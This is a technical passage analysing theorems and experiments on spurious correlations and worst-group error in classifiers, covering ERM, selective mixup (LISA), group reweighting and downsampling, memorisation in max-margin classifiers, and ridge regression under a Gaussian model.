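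So far p and the correlation have been separate settings, but a shortage of examples in one class can create correlations. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the label and present in half of all examples. With n positive examples, the chance that it takes the same value in all of them is 2^(1−n). For five positives this is 1 in 16, so among 100 independent irrelevant features, about six would look like perfect markers of the positive class. Extra negatives can show that most of these are spurious, because about half the negatives will share the same value. They help less with a feature that negatives rarely have, such as a copyright tag found mainly on positive images.

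With 100 positives, a perfect match by chance is practically impossible for any one feature, so Hackstein and Bender planted a correlation in their simulation on Camelyon17, the lymph-node scans. They chose 100 positive scans, 90% from one hospital source, and k times as many negatives, 10% from that source, and increased k up to 30. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, already trained on ordinary photographs. Each training batch was class-balanced in expectation. They measured average accuracy over the four groups.

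Accuracy was lowest at k = 1. It rose at moderate k, as the network's features separated the four groups more clearly, and fell again at k = 30. Hackstein and Bender conclude that extra negatives help at first but can't overcome the network's reliance on the hospital, and that severe imbalance eventually harms training.

In the Gaussian model, k should have no effect. At every k, r₁ − r₀ is 0.8 and a is 0.09, and the balanced batches hold p at 1/2, so the direction and the threshold do not change. The ordinary correlation in the raw data falls from 0.80 at k = 1 to 0.43 at k = 30, which would wrongly suggest a steady improvement. Over that range, the number of distinct negative images from the planted hospital rises from about 10 to 300. These extra negatives can improve the features the network learns, but the rare class's minority group, positives from elsewhere, stays at about 10 images.

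The simulation results don't include worst-group accuracy, so a good average could hide poor accuracy on those positives. It is also unclear how much of the decline at k = 30 is due to the hospital. In separate experiments with 100 positives and the hospital cue removed, the class-balanced classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also fell on Camelyon17, from 87.8% at k = 10 to 86.8% at k = 30. On two tasks built from CelebA, it rose over the same range, from 77.6% to 81.3% for detecting smiles and from 80.1% to 82.2% for recognising men.

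## What the published bounds prove, premise by premise

Several published theorems about ERM use this Gaussian model, but their premises differ. One comparison of ERM with a corrective method requires the core and spurious differences to point partly against each other, and another requires them to be orthogonal. As before, ω = Δ_coreᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_spur is the overlap between the two differences, and ‖v‖ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) is the length of v in noise units, so ‖Δ_core‖ = δ_c.

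### A lower bound on ERM's error

For balanced classes and domains, Yao and colleagues prove that ERM's worst-group error is at least

**Φ( (½ − Cα)‖Δ_pool‖ − (ξ + Cα)‖Δ_core‖ ).**

The terms are easiest to read at α = 0, where ERM's boundary is perpendicular (in noise units) to the pooled difference.

1. The mean of waterbirds on water lies ½‖Δ_pool‖ from the boundary, on the positive side.
2. The mean of landbirds on water is one core difference away from it. Since ξ is the cosine between the core and pooled differences, only ξ‖Δ_core‖ of that step points back towards the boundary.
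3. The mean of landbirds on water therefore sits at ½‖Δ_pool‖ − ξ‖Δ_core‖. If this is positive, the mean is on the wrong side. Either way, the group's error is Φ of this number.

For orthogonal differences, ‖Δ_pool‖ = √(δ_c² + δ_s²) and ξ‖Δ_core‖ = δ_c²/‖Δ_pool‖ at α = 0. The expression then becomes Φ((δ_s² − δ_c²)/(2√(δ_c² + δ_s²))), which equals the exact minority error given earlier with κ = 1.

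The two Cα terms account for minority examples, which turn the ERM direction away from the pooled difference by an amount roughly proportional to α when α is small. The substitution mistake noted earlier also causes an error proportional to α, so a larger C covers it.

Yao and colleagues don't give a value for C, saying only that it depends "on the true parameters". In the running example (δ_c = δ_s = 2, no overlap, α = 0.025), the bound is Φ(−0.141 − 0.117C). The exact error is 42.3%, while the bound is 39.8% with C = 1 and 23.3% with C = 5. Once C exceeds about 7.3, the bound falls below 15.9%, which is already the lowest error any classifier can achieve.

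No single C works for every dataset either. Judged against the exact formula, C = 0.6 is large enough for every α in the running example, but with δ_s = 20, as in the 2020 simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, C must be at least 11 at α = 0.025. The bound is therefore informative only when α is small, and it isn't needed for computing errors because the exact formula gives them. It is mainly useful as a step in proving a theorem about a different training method.

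### The theorem on selective mixing

Mixup replaces training examples with weighted averages of pairs and averages their labels with the same weights. The weights are λ and 1 − λ, with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the pairs are random, mixup multiplies Var(x) and Cov(x, y) by the same number, so with unlimited data it learns exactly what ERM learns.

Yao and colleagues choose the pairs selectively. Their method, LISA, mixes examples that share a label but come from different domains, or that share a domain but have different labels. Both kinds of pairing remove the correlation between domain and label from the training data. Their Theorem 1 states that LISA's worst-group error is lower than that of ERM and of ordinary mixup, up to a sampling term. These are its premises, with C again an unspecified constant:

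| Premise | Meaning for the four clouds | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Half the data in each class and each domain | Both minority groups have share α | Holds |
| Equal covariances | All clouds have the same shape | Holds |
| Same class difference in both domains | The means form a parallelogram | Holds |
| ξ < ‖Δ_pool‖/‖Δ_core‖ − Cα | ω > −ρδ_s², with some margin | Holds if C is below 24 |
| ξ < ‖Δ_core‖/‖Δ_pool‖ − Cα | ω < 0, with some margin | Fails |
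| E[λ²]/max(Var λ, ¼) ≥ ‖Δ_pool‖² + ‖Δ_pool‖‖Δ_core‖ | The right-hand side is at most 2 | Fails (12.6) |

The first three premises are the assumptions behind the balanced model, and real data break all of them to some degree. The previous section covered unequal classes. Unequal covariances create gaps between groups even when domain and label are uncorrelated. Suppose a single core feature has class means of ±1, with a standard deviation of 1 in domain R and 2 in domain G. A threshold at zero then misclassifies 15.9% of examples in R and 30.9% in G. Keeping the standard deviation at 1 but halving the difference between class means in G gives the same error rates. A theorem can show that the whole gap comes from the correlation only if its premises rule out both unequal covariances and unequal class separation.

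### The ceiling on ξ

The premise that ξ is below ‖Δ_core‖/‖Δ_pool‖ looks like a mild way of saying that the spurious correlation is strong. Writing out ξ gives

Δ_coreᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_pool / (‖Δ_core‖‖Δ_pool‖) < ‖Δ_core‖/‖Δ_pool‖,

and multiplying both sides by ‖Δ_core‖‖Δ_pool‖ leaves

Δ_coreᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_pool < δ_c².

Since Δ_pool = Δ_core + ρΔ_spur, the left-hand side is δ_c² + ρω. The premise therefore reduces to ρω < 0, and because ρ is positive, **ω must be negative**. When the differences are orthogonal, ξ equals the ceiling at any correlation strength, so the strict inequality fails.

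The other ceiling reduces in the same way to ω > −ρδ_s². This is the condition found earlier for the minority groups, rather than the majority groups, to have the higher error under ERM. Together the two ceilings confine the theorem to

−ρδ_s² < ω < 0.

In this range, the features that identify a waterbird partly resemble those that identify a land background. That may happen in some datasets, but it isn't what people usually mean by a strong spurious correlation.

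The upper limit comes from how the proof is set up. Yao and colleagues write LISA's weights as a positive combination of Σ⁻¹Δ_pool and Σ⁻¹Δ_core, then divide by the coefficient of Σ⁻¹Δ_pool. That coefficient is proportional to −ω, so it is zero in the orthogonal case, and the proof cannot divide by it. LISA's weights still point exactly along Σ⁻¹Δ_core in that case, which is the direction with the lowest possible worst-group error.

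### The condition on the mixing weight

The last premise in the table is even more restrictive. The variance of a number between 0 and 1 is never above ¼, so the premise simplifies to

4E[λ²] ≥ ‖Δ_pool‖² + ‖Δ_pool‖‖Δ_core‖.

The proof assumes that the distribution of λ is symmetric, so E[λ²] can't exceed ½ and the left-hand side can't exceed 2. The left-hand side reaches 2 only if λ is always 0 or 1, in which case LISA doesn't mix anything. If λ is uniform, the limit is 4/3.

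‖Δ_pool‖ is therefore below √2. When minority groups are very rare, ERM's error in the majority groups is close to Φ(−½‖Δ_pool‖), so the theorem applies only where ERM gets at least 24% of *majority* examples wrong. In the paper's experiments on Waterbirds, ERM had an average error of 3.0%.

This premise seems unnecessary, at least when ξ is positive. The proof uses it to keep the coefficient of Σ⁻¹Δ_core positive, which the first upper bound on ξ already guarantees.

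### A case where the theorem fails

The premises in the table don't always lead to the conclusion. Take two features with independent noise of standard deviation 1, a core difference of (1, 0) and a spurious difference of (−0.7, 0.5), and let the minority groups be so rare that terms in α are negligible. The pooled difference is then (0.3, 0.5), with length 0.583, and ξ = 0.3/0.583 ≈ 0.51. This is below both ceilings, which are 0.58 and 1.71. With uniform λ the last premise also holds, since 0.34 + 0.583 = 0.92 is less than 4/3. The exact errors are:

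| Method | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.2% | 38.5% |
| LISA, pairs with the same label | 20.1% | 43.6% |
| LISA, pairs from the same domain | 20.8% | 42.9% |

Both versions of LISA have a higher worst-group error than ERM. They greatly reduce error on the minority groups, but the majority groups then have the highest error. Removing the correlation brings the weights close to the core direction, along which domain R gets lower scores than domain G because ω is negative. ERM's weight on the spurious difference happens to cancel most of this effect.

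The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Let r = ‖Δ_pool‖/‖Δ_core‖. When r is below 1, the argument works only if ξ < r/(2 − r), but Yao and colleagues write the weaker condition ξ < r. Here r/(2 − r) is 0.41, so the correct condition excludes the example. The condition on λ forces r below 1 whenever δ_c is above 1, so this case is not a rare exception.

Selective mixing also works in cases that the theorem leaves out. In the running example with ω = 2, ERM has a minority error of 45.6%, and mixing pairs with the same label (uniform λ) cuts the worst-group error to 26.5%.

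A second theorem makes the same comparison for a domain absent from training. It assumes that the new domain has the same covariance and class difference as the training domains. It keeps the ceiling ‖Δ_core‖/‖Δ_pool‖ and the condition on λ, so it too excludes the orthogonal case. The proof uses an assumption that the theorem doesn't state, that the new domain's offset from the training mean has a particular length. It also swaps the definitions of two of the cosines.

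### The orthogonal case

Welfert and colleagues assume orthogonality, ω = 0, which is just outside the range that Yao and colleagues cover. Their Theorem 2 compares ERM with three corrections:

- downsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest
- upweighting, which multiplies each group's loss by the inverse of its share
- mixing pairs with the same label from different domains, as in LISA

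With squared loss and unlimited data, all three have a worst-group error of Φ(−δ_c/2), and ERM's worst-group error is higher at every α below ¼. This result contains no unspecified constant and does not require α to be small.

Part of this result doesn't require the Gaussian model. Upweighting multiplies the loss in group g by 1/(4π_g), where π_g is the group's share of the data. The average over all examples already weights that loss by π_g, so the shares cancel and each group counts for a quarter. Downsampling has the same objective, so the two methods have the same minimiser for any loss and any data distribution, as Welfert and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1. Adding the same penalty on large weights to both methods doesn't change this.

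The strict gap between ERM and balanced training also holds for cross-entropy. As derived earlier, κ = 1 − 2q, where q is the minority groups' share of the total residual. If κ were zero or negative, minority examples would be classified at least as well as majority examples, so q would be at most the minority share of the data, 2α. But then κ would be at least 1 − 4α, which is positive, contradicting the assumption. So κ is positive under ERM and zero on balanced data, and minority error rises with κ.

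The orthogonality premise is harder to drop. Using the general formula for κ with squared loss, the difference between ERM's κ and that of balanced training has the same sign as

1 + (δ_s² + ρω)/4.

This is positive whenever ω is positive. The minority groups then have the highest error under both methods, so ERM still does worse than balanced training, provided δ_c is at most 4 and the two differences are not parallel. However, the corrections no longer give the same result. At ω = 2 in the running example, the worst-group error is 24.4% for balanced training and 26.5% for mixing.

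When ω is negative, balanced training can have a higher worst-group error than ERM. In the two-feature example above, the error is about 43% for balanced training and 41.2% for ERM. Balancing the groups therefore doesn't guarantee a lower worst-group error, even with unlimited data and a perfectly Gaussian population.

### Splitting the error into two alignments

Park and colleagues use the model to justify SCER, a training penalty on a network's features. Their theorem writes the worst-group error of a classifier with weights β as

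Φ( ±½ cor(β, Δ_spur)‖Δ_spur‖_Σ − ½ cor(β, Δ_core)‖Δ_core‖_Σ ),

where cor measures how closely the weights align with each difference. Each product is just the change in the score across that difference, divided by the noise in the score. In the running example, the spurious product is 1.21 and the core product is 1.60. Half the difference is 0.194, and Φ(−0.194) gives the usual 42.3%.

The theorem assumes that some groups are almost absent from training, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption, but the formula holds without it. When classes and domains are balanced, the boundary passes through the centre of the parallelogram at every α, so the split holds for *any* weights. Rarity matters only for their separate result about the direction of ERM's weights.

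Because the formula is an identity, it can't show that a particular penalty will work. The penalty also differs from the theorem in several ways:

- The theorem's Σ is the covariance within a group, but the training procedure uses the covariance of all the features pooled together, which includes the differences between groups.
- Park and colleagues measure lengths with Σ instead of Σ⁻¹, so cor isn't confined to the range from −1 to 1. For a single feature with a standard deviation of 0.5, it can be 4.
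- The penalty averages cor over the classes. If a two-class network has opposite weight vectors for its two classes, that average is zero no matter how much the network relies on the background.

The theorem supports the general aim of lowering the spurious term while raising the core term, but experiments are needed to show whether SCER does this.

### The cost of using one classifier

As shown earlier, no single classifier can have a worst-group error below Φ(−δ_c/2) when the core and spurious differences are orthogonal. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* proves this for linear classifiers in a different way, using one core and one spurious feature with independent noise. Let w_c and w_s be the classifier's weights on them, in units where the noise is 1. The majority and minority margins are (w_cδ_c ± w_sδ_s)/(2‖w‖), with ‖w‖ here the ordinary length. The smaller of the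 two is

(w_cδ_c − |w_s|δ_s)/(2‖w‖) ≤ δ_c/2,

because dropping the second term can only increase it and w_c is never larger than ‖w‖. Equality requires w_s = 0, so only the classifier that ignores the spurious feature attains the floor.

This argument doesn't use the group shares, so the floor is the same at every α. A single classifier's disadvantage relative to separate ones for the majority and minority groups grows with δ_s, the distance between the domains, though the paper describes it as growing with the strength of the spurious correlation.

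The paper also states a general version, in which a single classifier has higher worst-group error than the best classifiers for the two pairs of groups, each used on its own pair, whenever those two classifiers differ. This is not true in general. When δ_c = 2, δ_s = 1 and ω = 1, the best classifier for the minority groups has 19.3% error on those groups, and the best classifier for the majority groups, which has different weights, has 9.3% error on the majority groups. But the minority groups' classifier also has 19.3% error on the majority groups, so using it everywhere gives the same worst-group error as using both. The proof for orthogonal features is unaffected.

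### What rarity does to the estimates

All the comparisons so far assume unlimited data. With n training examples and p features (p was the share of the rarer class in the previous section), Welfert and colleagues give the following rates for the squared error in the estimated weights, where n_min is the number of examples in the smallest group:

| Method | Squared error in the weights | Worst-group error it approaches |
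|---|---|---|
| ERM | p/n | Above Φ(−δ_c/2) |
| Upweighting | p/n | Φ(−δ_c/2) |
| Downsampling | p/n_min | Φ(−δ_c/2) |
| Mixing within a class | p·log n/n + p/n_min | Φ(−δ_c/2) |

These are orders of magnitude, with constant factors left out. The last column is for orthogonal differences.

ERM estimates its weights from all n examples, so they converge quickly, but to a solution that is biased against minority groups. Downsampling converges to a better solution but has much less data to estimate it from. Mixing is similarly limited because it draws half of each pair from a small group and reuses the same few examples many times.

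Yao and colleagues' theorem includes the sampling term p·log n/n + p/(αn). Each minority group has about αn examples, so this term has the same rate as the table gives for mixing. Their proof derives the term for the *squared* error in the weights, but then bounds the change in group error by the unsquared error. The theorem should therefore use the square root of this term. If p/(αn) is 0.01, for example, its square root is 0.1.

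The rate for upweighting is also less favourable than it looks. It holds for a fixed α as n grows, but the constant it leaves out increases as minority groups become rarer. Upweighting has about as much sampling error as training on n/E[c²] equally weighted examples, where c is an example's weight. In the balanced case,

E[c²] = 1/(8α) + 1/(8(½ − α)).

With n = 4,000 and α = 0.025, E[c²] is 5.3, so upweighting gives an effective sample of 760 examples, while downsampling would keep 400. Upweighting therefore uses the data better, but only by a factor of about two, and for small α both sample sizes depend on αn rather than n.

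A rough calculation shows when scarce data matters more than a biased target. Suppose that all but two of the features are pure noise. Least squares gives each of them a small random weight, which adds about σ²p/(N − p) to the squared length of the weight vector (in noise units), where N is the number of examples used and σ² is the variance of the residual. This makes the score noisier without moving the classes apart. On balanced data with δ_c = 2, the error becomes approximately

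Φ( −√((N − p)/(N + p)) ).

The same adjustment applies to ERM, with its own margin and residual. For the running example with n = 4,000, so that downsampling leaves N = 400, the approximate worst-group errors are:

| Features p | ERM | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.3% | 16.5% |
| 100 | 42.5% | 21.9% |
| 300 | 42.8% | 35.3% |
| 380 | 42.9% | 43.6% |

ERM's error hardly changes, and almost all of it comes from the objective. Downsampling loses its advantage only when there are nearly as many features as examples left in the downsampled set.

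Waterbirds is well beyond that point. The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features, but downsampling leaves only 224 images. With more features than images, the least-squares weights are not unique, and a linear classifier can usually fit every training example. These rates therefore no longer describe what it learns.

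## When the model can fit every training example

In the earlier analysis, minority examples pulled κ below ρ because they had a disproportionately large share of the residual. A model that fits every training example, as most large networks can, has almost no residual left in any group, so this effect disappears. If the model can fit every example while relying on the background, the average loss no longer penalises that reliance.

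### Memorising through noise features

Sagawa and colleagues study this case in a version of the Gaussian model with one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features unrelated to label or domain. Each noise feature has variance V/N, so the squared length of an example's noise vector is about V, however large N is. The inner product of two different examples' noise vectors is about V/√N in size, so the vectors are nearly at right angles when N is large.

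Suppose a classifier gives a training photograph of a waterbird on land a score that is too low by h. Adding h/V times that photograph's noise vector to the weights raises its score by h, but changes the score of any other image by only about h/√N. Memorisation here means correcting the training photograph in this way while a new waterbird on land, which has different noise, still gets almost the same wrong score.

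### Why loss weights stop mattering

With enough noise features, many different weight vectors separate the training data, and the training procedure determines which one we get. For logistic loss without a penalty on the weights, gradient descent converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier. This is the unit vector w that makes the smallest margin on any training example as large as possible:

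maximise minᵢ yᵢwᵀxᵢ subject to ‖w‖ = 1,

where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length. Equivalently, it points along the shortest w for which every yᵢwᵀxᵢ is at least 1.

Giving minority examples more weight in the loss doesn't change this direction. Take a unit vector that separates the data with margins mᵢ, and multiply it by a large number t. The logistic loss on example i is then close to e^(−tmᵢ). With a loss weight cᵢ it becomes

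cᵢe^(−tmᵢ) = e^(−t(mᵢ − (log cᵢ)/t)),

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by (log cᵢ)/t. To balance the groups in Waterbirds, we would weight waterbirds on land 62 times as heavily as landbirds on land. Since log 62 ≈ 4.1, this is worth 0.04 of margin at t = 100 and 0.004 at t = 1,000. As training continues t grows without limit, and weighted training converges to the same classifier as ERM.

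### The price of memorising

Correcting a shortfall of h adds h²/V to the squared length of w, so the shortest separator avoids memorising examples where possible. Sagawa and colleagues compare two ways of doing this.

- **Spurious feature only.** If this feature has very little noise, a moderate weight on it fits all the majority examples, leaving only the n_min minority examples to memorise. The squared length is at most a constant plus another constant times n_min/V.
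- **Core feature only.** Minority examples are no harder than the rest, but the core feature is noisy, so a fixed fraction of *all* n examples fall short. The squared length is at least a constant times n/V.

When minority examples are rare enough, the first separator is shorter.

If the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal, we can write down the whole problem. Let mᵢ be the margin that an example gets from the core and spurious features alone, with weights w_c and w_s. Its shortfall is max(0, 1 − mᵢ), and the squared length to minimise is

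w_c² + w_s² + (1/V) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ)².

This is pooled training again, because the sum is an ordinary loss (the squared hinge) over all examples, whatever their group, and the other two terms penalize large weights. Minority examples still have some influence, through the length of w instead of through training error, but loss weights can't increase that influence.

Solving this numerically for the running example (δ_c = δ_s = 2, α = 0.025) gives κ ≈ 0.71 and a minority error of about 41% when n is much larger than V. As V grows relative to n, memorising becomes easier and κ rises towards ρ = 0.9, where minority error is 47%. With squared loss, ERM on the two features alone had a minority error of 42%, so memorisation makes ERM only slightly worse here, if at all. But it stops the usual remedy, weighting the groups equally, from working. Without noise features, that weighting would have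 cut the error to 15.9%.

### The theorem and the simulations

The same point helps in reading the main theorem of Sagawa and colleagues. They prove that, with enough noise features, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. The premises are:

- at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, and at least 100 minority examples
- a noise variance of at least 1 in the core feature, so that δ_c is at most 2
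- a noise variance of at most 1/(16 log(100n_maj)) in the spurious feature, where n_maj is the number of majority examples
- V of at most n_maj/360,000

Together these require at least 200,000 training examples and a δ_s of about 33 or more.

For comparison, they show that a model with no noise features, trained on unlimited data with the groups weighted equally, has a worst-group error below 1/4 (the exact figure is Φ(−1) = 15.9% when δ_c = 2). This small model does well only because of the weights. Without them, its minority error would be Φ(−1 + log(2,000)/2) = 99.7%, by the formula for a classifier that can identify the domain. In their experiments too, ERM has poor worst-group error whatever the size of the model.

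The simulations use the population described earlier (δ_c = 2 and δ_s = 20), with 3,000 training examples and a majority fraction of 0.9. To vary the model's size, Sagawa and colleagues passed the features through a layer of fixed random weights and trained a logistic regression on its outputs, weighting the groups equally. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, still well above the 15.9% that the core features allow, and it came from a model too small to fit the training data. For very large models, worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, even though their average error was lower.

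They then varied the majority fraction and the noise in the spurious features. A rough count of how many training examples each kind of feature misclassifies on its own, and would therefore need to memorise, explains most of the results:

| Training data | Core only | Spurious only | Very large models, compared with small ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority fraction 0.9, δ_s = 20 | 476 | 300 | Worse on the worst group |
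| Majority fraction 0.5, δ_s = 20 | 476 | 1,500 | Better |
| Majority fraction 0.9, δ_s = 2 | 476 | 681 | Near the tipping point |

The count isn't exact, partly because a real classifier combines both kinds of feature. It gives a tipping point at a spurious-core information ratio of about 2, but in the simulations small models did better once the ratio reached about 1. Reducing the noise in the spurious features barely affected the small models, which relied mainly on the core features. Raising the majority fraction did hurt them, presumably because it left fewer minority examples to learn from.

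### Is memorisation necessary?

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) argues that spurious correlations don't always cause poor generalisation by themselves, and that the damage comes from combining them with memorisation. In their demonstration, domain and label agreed in 90% of training examples, and they scaled up the spurious feature so that the classifier would learn it faster. Without noise features, the classifier relied on the spurious feature at first but eventually switched to the core feature, and did well on new minority examples. With noise features, it memorised the minority examples and never switched.

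Their theorem describes the same contrast as the amount of data grows to infinity and the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero. Test accuracy approaches 100% in the first case, but in the second the classifier predicts the domain instead of the label.

The first half of this result needs a core feature with almost no noise. If the core feature is noisy, ERM relies on the background and fails on rare groups even when it can't memorise anything, as the exact error rates showed. With a perfect core feature, the failure depends on memorisation.

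### Label noise

Wrong labels make the second route more likely. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) assumes core features that separate the classes perfectly, and then flips each training label with probability η. A classifier that uses the core features has to memorise only the flipped examples, nη in total. A classifier that uses the spurious features has to memorise the minority examples with correct labels and the majority examples with flipped ones:

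n[(1 − p_maj)(1 − η) + p_maj η].

The difference is n(1 − p_maj)(1 − 2η), which shrinks as η grows. With 1,000 examples and a majority fraction of 0.99, a model that uses the core features memorises ten fewer examples if the labels are clean, but only five fewer if a quarter are wrong. The paper's theorem contains the same expression. It assumes that the core solution needs larger weights, and shows that the spurious solution is shorter overall once the extra squared length of those weights exceeds a constant times the reduction in memorised examples.

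In a simulation with those numbers and 3,000 noise features, logistic regression classified new minority examples almost perfectly when trained on clean labels. Minority error rose much faster than majority error as the noise increased, and more data reduced both.

In the population model with squared loss, uniform label noise doesn't change the direction of w, because it multiplies Cov(x, y) by 1 − 2η and leaves Var(x) the same.

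### Scaling the outputs by group

Loss weights fail because they multiply the exponential from outside, where their effect fades during training. Kini and colleagues' vector-scaling loss avoids this by putting a factor inside the exponential, multiplying the score of each example in group g by Δ_g during training. The shortest separator must then satisfy Δ_g yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1, so a group with Δ_g = 0.05 needs a margin of at least 20, while a group with Δ_g = 0.95 needs only about 1.05.

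Behnia and colleagues analyse an exponential version of this loss for a linear classifier with p features and independent noise of variance 1. They set Δ for the majority and minority examples close to each one's share of the data, and tune the loss weights to match. With R = (δ_c² + δ_s²)/4 as the total signal, they prove a worst-group error of at most

Φ(−cR/√p)

for some positive constant c. This vanishes if R grows faster than √p, whatever the imbalance ratio. The result requires the core signal to be at least as strong as the spurious one (δ_c ≥ δ_s). It also requires p to be much larger than both Rn and n² log n.

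A short calculation shows why the scaling works. With so many dimensions, each example reaches its required margin almost entirely through its own noise, and enters the weights in proportion to 1/Δ_g. The majority examples then contribute n_maj × (n/n_maj) = n in total, and the minority examples contribute n_min × (n/n_min) = n. The two sets contain the spurious difference with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves the core difference. If Δ_g is the same for everyone, majority examples contribute τ times as much, where τ is the imbalance ratio, and most of the spurious difference remains. (An exact balance would cancel it even if it were somewhat stronger than the core difference. The proof needs δ_c ≥ δ_s because it controls each contribution only up to a constant factor.)

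Their second theorem shows that loss weights and additive adjustments to the score can't replace the scaling. As p grows, worst-group error goes to zero with the scaled loss but can stay above a fixed level without the scaling. Their numerical example of this contrast sets n = p^(1/8) and τ = p^(5/16), which leaves fewer than one minority example. The contrast still holds for n = p^(1/4), R = p^(9/16) and τ = p^(3/16) with δ_c = δ_s, which satisfy the conditions and leave about p^(1/16) minority examples.

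Behnia and colleagues also show that, under the scaled loss, a small fraction ξ of wrong labels raises the bound on worst-group error by only ξ, even though the classifier fits those labels too.

### Can any separator ignore the background?

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, appear to contradict this. They prove that in some settings, *every* learning rule that separates its training data with a positive margin has a robust error of at least 1/2, although a rule that doesn't separate the data can achieve a robust error close to zero.

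The training data come from two environments, with N₁ and N₂ examples. The class means are ±(μ_c + θμ_s), where θ is 1 in the first environment and θ₂ in the second. The first environment corresponds to the majority groups. A second environment with θ₂ = −1 would correspond to the minority groups, and in one with θ₂ = 0 the class means don't differ along the spurious feature. Robust error is the highest error for any θ between −1 and 1. The margin is linear in θ, so the highest error occurs at θ = −1 or θ = 1, and robust error equals worst-group error.

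The proof first shows that only the part of w built from the training examples matters. The directions of μ_c and μ_s are random, so the rest of w is almost unrelated to them. That leaves w ≈ Σβᵢyᵢxᵢ. If w and typical examples have length 1, then Σβᵢ² ≈ 1, and each βᵢ must be at least about γ for its example to have a margin of γ.

Let B₁ and B₂ be the sums of βᵢ over the two environments, and r_c and r_s the lengths of μ_c and μ_s. The core component of the classifier is then (B₁ + B₂)r_c², and the spurious component is (B₁ + θ₂B₂)r_s². When θ₂ = 0, nothing offsets B₁, which is at least N₁γ, and B₂ can't exceed √N₂. The spurious component is therefore at least as large as the core component, which makes the robust error at least 1/2, whenever

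r_s²/r_c² ≥ 1 + √N₂/(N₁γ).

Up to a constant factor, this is the premise that Wald and colleagues use.

| | Behnia and colleagues | Wald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | One particular separator has vanishing worst-group error | All separators with margin γ have an error of at least 1/2 |
| Signal | Core at least as strong as spurious | Spurious stronger than core by a constant factor or more |
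| Rarer part of the data | Spurious difference fully reversed | θ₂ above −N₁γ/√(288N₂) |

No dataset satisfies both signal conditions, which is enough to rule out a contradiction. The last row also matters. With θ₂ = −1, the spurious component vanishes if B₂ = B₁, which the scaled loss achieves. A classifier of length 1 then has B₁ = B₂ = √(N₁N₂/(N₁ + N₂)), so N₁γ is below √N₂. For a separator with this margin, the theorem covers only values of θ₂ above about −0.06, which excludes θ₂ = −1.

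Wald and colleagues state their theorem for γ up to 1/(4√N), where N = N₁ + N₂. At that limit, the theorem covers θ₂ = −1 only if the first environment has more than about 4,600 times as many examples as the second. In Waterbirds, the ratio of majority to minority examples is 19. The theorem therefore applies mainly to data in which the background is sometimes uninformative, and much less to data in which its correlation with the label is sometimes reversed. When the correlation is reversed, minority examples can cancel the spurious difference if they get enough weight in w.

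Their own remedy avoids fitting every training example. It trains one classifier per environment on half the data, then uses the other half to choose how to combine the two, requiring class +1 examples to have the same average score in both environments. This second stage fits only two numbers, so it can't memorise its half of the data.

In a simulation with 800 and 100 examples and θ₂ = 0, standard methods for ignoring the spurious feature beat ERM when there were few features, but lost their advantage once there were enough to fit the training data. The two-stage method remained robust. On Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalise missed detections between backgrounds stopped working for an ordinary linear classifier at about 1,000 random features. With the two-stage method, the penalty still narrowed the gap between backgrounds by 20% on average.

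### Gaussian tails

A max-margin classifier can also tilt towards the background without any noise features. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) traces this to the outermost points of each group, which determine the max-margin boundary. The largest of k draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log k) standard deviations above the mean, so the outermost points of a bigger group tend to lie further from its mean.

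When two features have independent Gaussian noise, the outermost points of a group form a rough circle around its mean. The radius is about 5.26 for a majority group of a million examples and 3.72 for a minority group of a thousand. Within a class, the two centres are δ_s apart, so the smaller circle lies inside the larger one if δ_s is less than 5.26 − 3.72 = 1.54. The classifier is then the same as one trained without the minority examples, with κ = 1. If the noise is uniform on a disc instead, the circles have the same radius however many examples each group has, and the max-margin classifier converges to the core-only one. With Gaussian noise, discarding majority examples until the groups are the same size also makes the radii equal.

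This mechanism requires a small spurious difference, whereas the memorisation results require a large one. Its effect on error is also tiny. The training data are separable only if the class means are more than about 5.26 standard deviations from the boundary, and at that distance a core-only classifier misclassifies about 0.7 in ten million examples. With δ_s = 1.54, the tilt raises the minority error to about 1.8 in ten million. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that discarding data helps in this setting, but the reduction in error is far smaller than the 40% errors on Waterbirds.

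Their experiments also suggest that memorisation in the last layer doesn't fully explain the failure on rare groups. They reduced the 2,048 last-layer features of a trained ResNet-50 to four, which kept about 99% of the variance, and fitted a linear classifier. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA, much the same as with all the features. A linear classifier on four features has little capacity to memorise thousands of images, although earlier layers of the network may already have memorised some of them.

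### Regularisation

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies a case in which the label is a linear function of the core features plus random noise. Once we know the core features, the spurious (background) features tell us nothing more about the label, unlike in the Gaussian mixture, where the core features are only noisy evidence of the label. With more examples than features, least squares therefore doesn't rely on the spurious features on average, but it does if we add a ridge penalty, λ times the squared length of the weights.

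Two features are enough to see how. Suppose that the core and spurious features both have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the label is the core feature plus noise. With unlimited data, the weights are

- core: (1 + λ − 0.81)/((1 + λ)² − 0.81)
- spurious: 0.9λ/((1 + λ)² − 0.81)

At λ = 0, the weights on the core and spurious features are 1 and 0. At λ = 0.1 they are 0.725 and 0.225, because splitting the weight between two correlated features makes the weight vector shorter. If the correlation holds, the spurious feature partly makes up for the smaller core weight, and the average prediction when the core feature is 1 is 0.725 + 0.225 × 0.9 ≈ 0.93. If the two features are independent, it is only 0.725.

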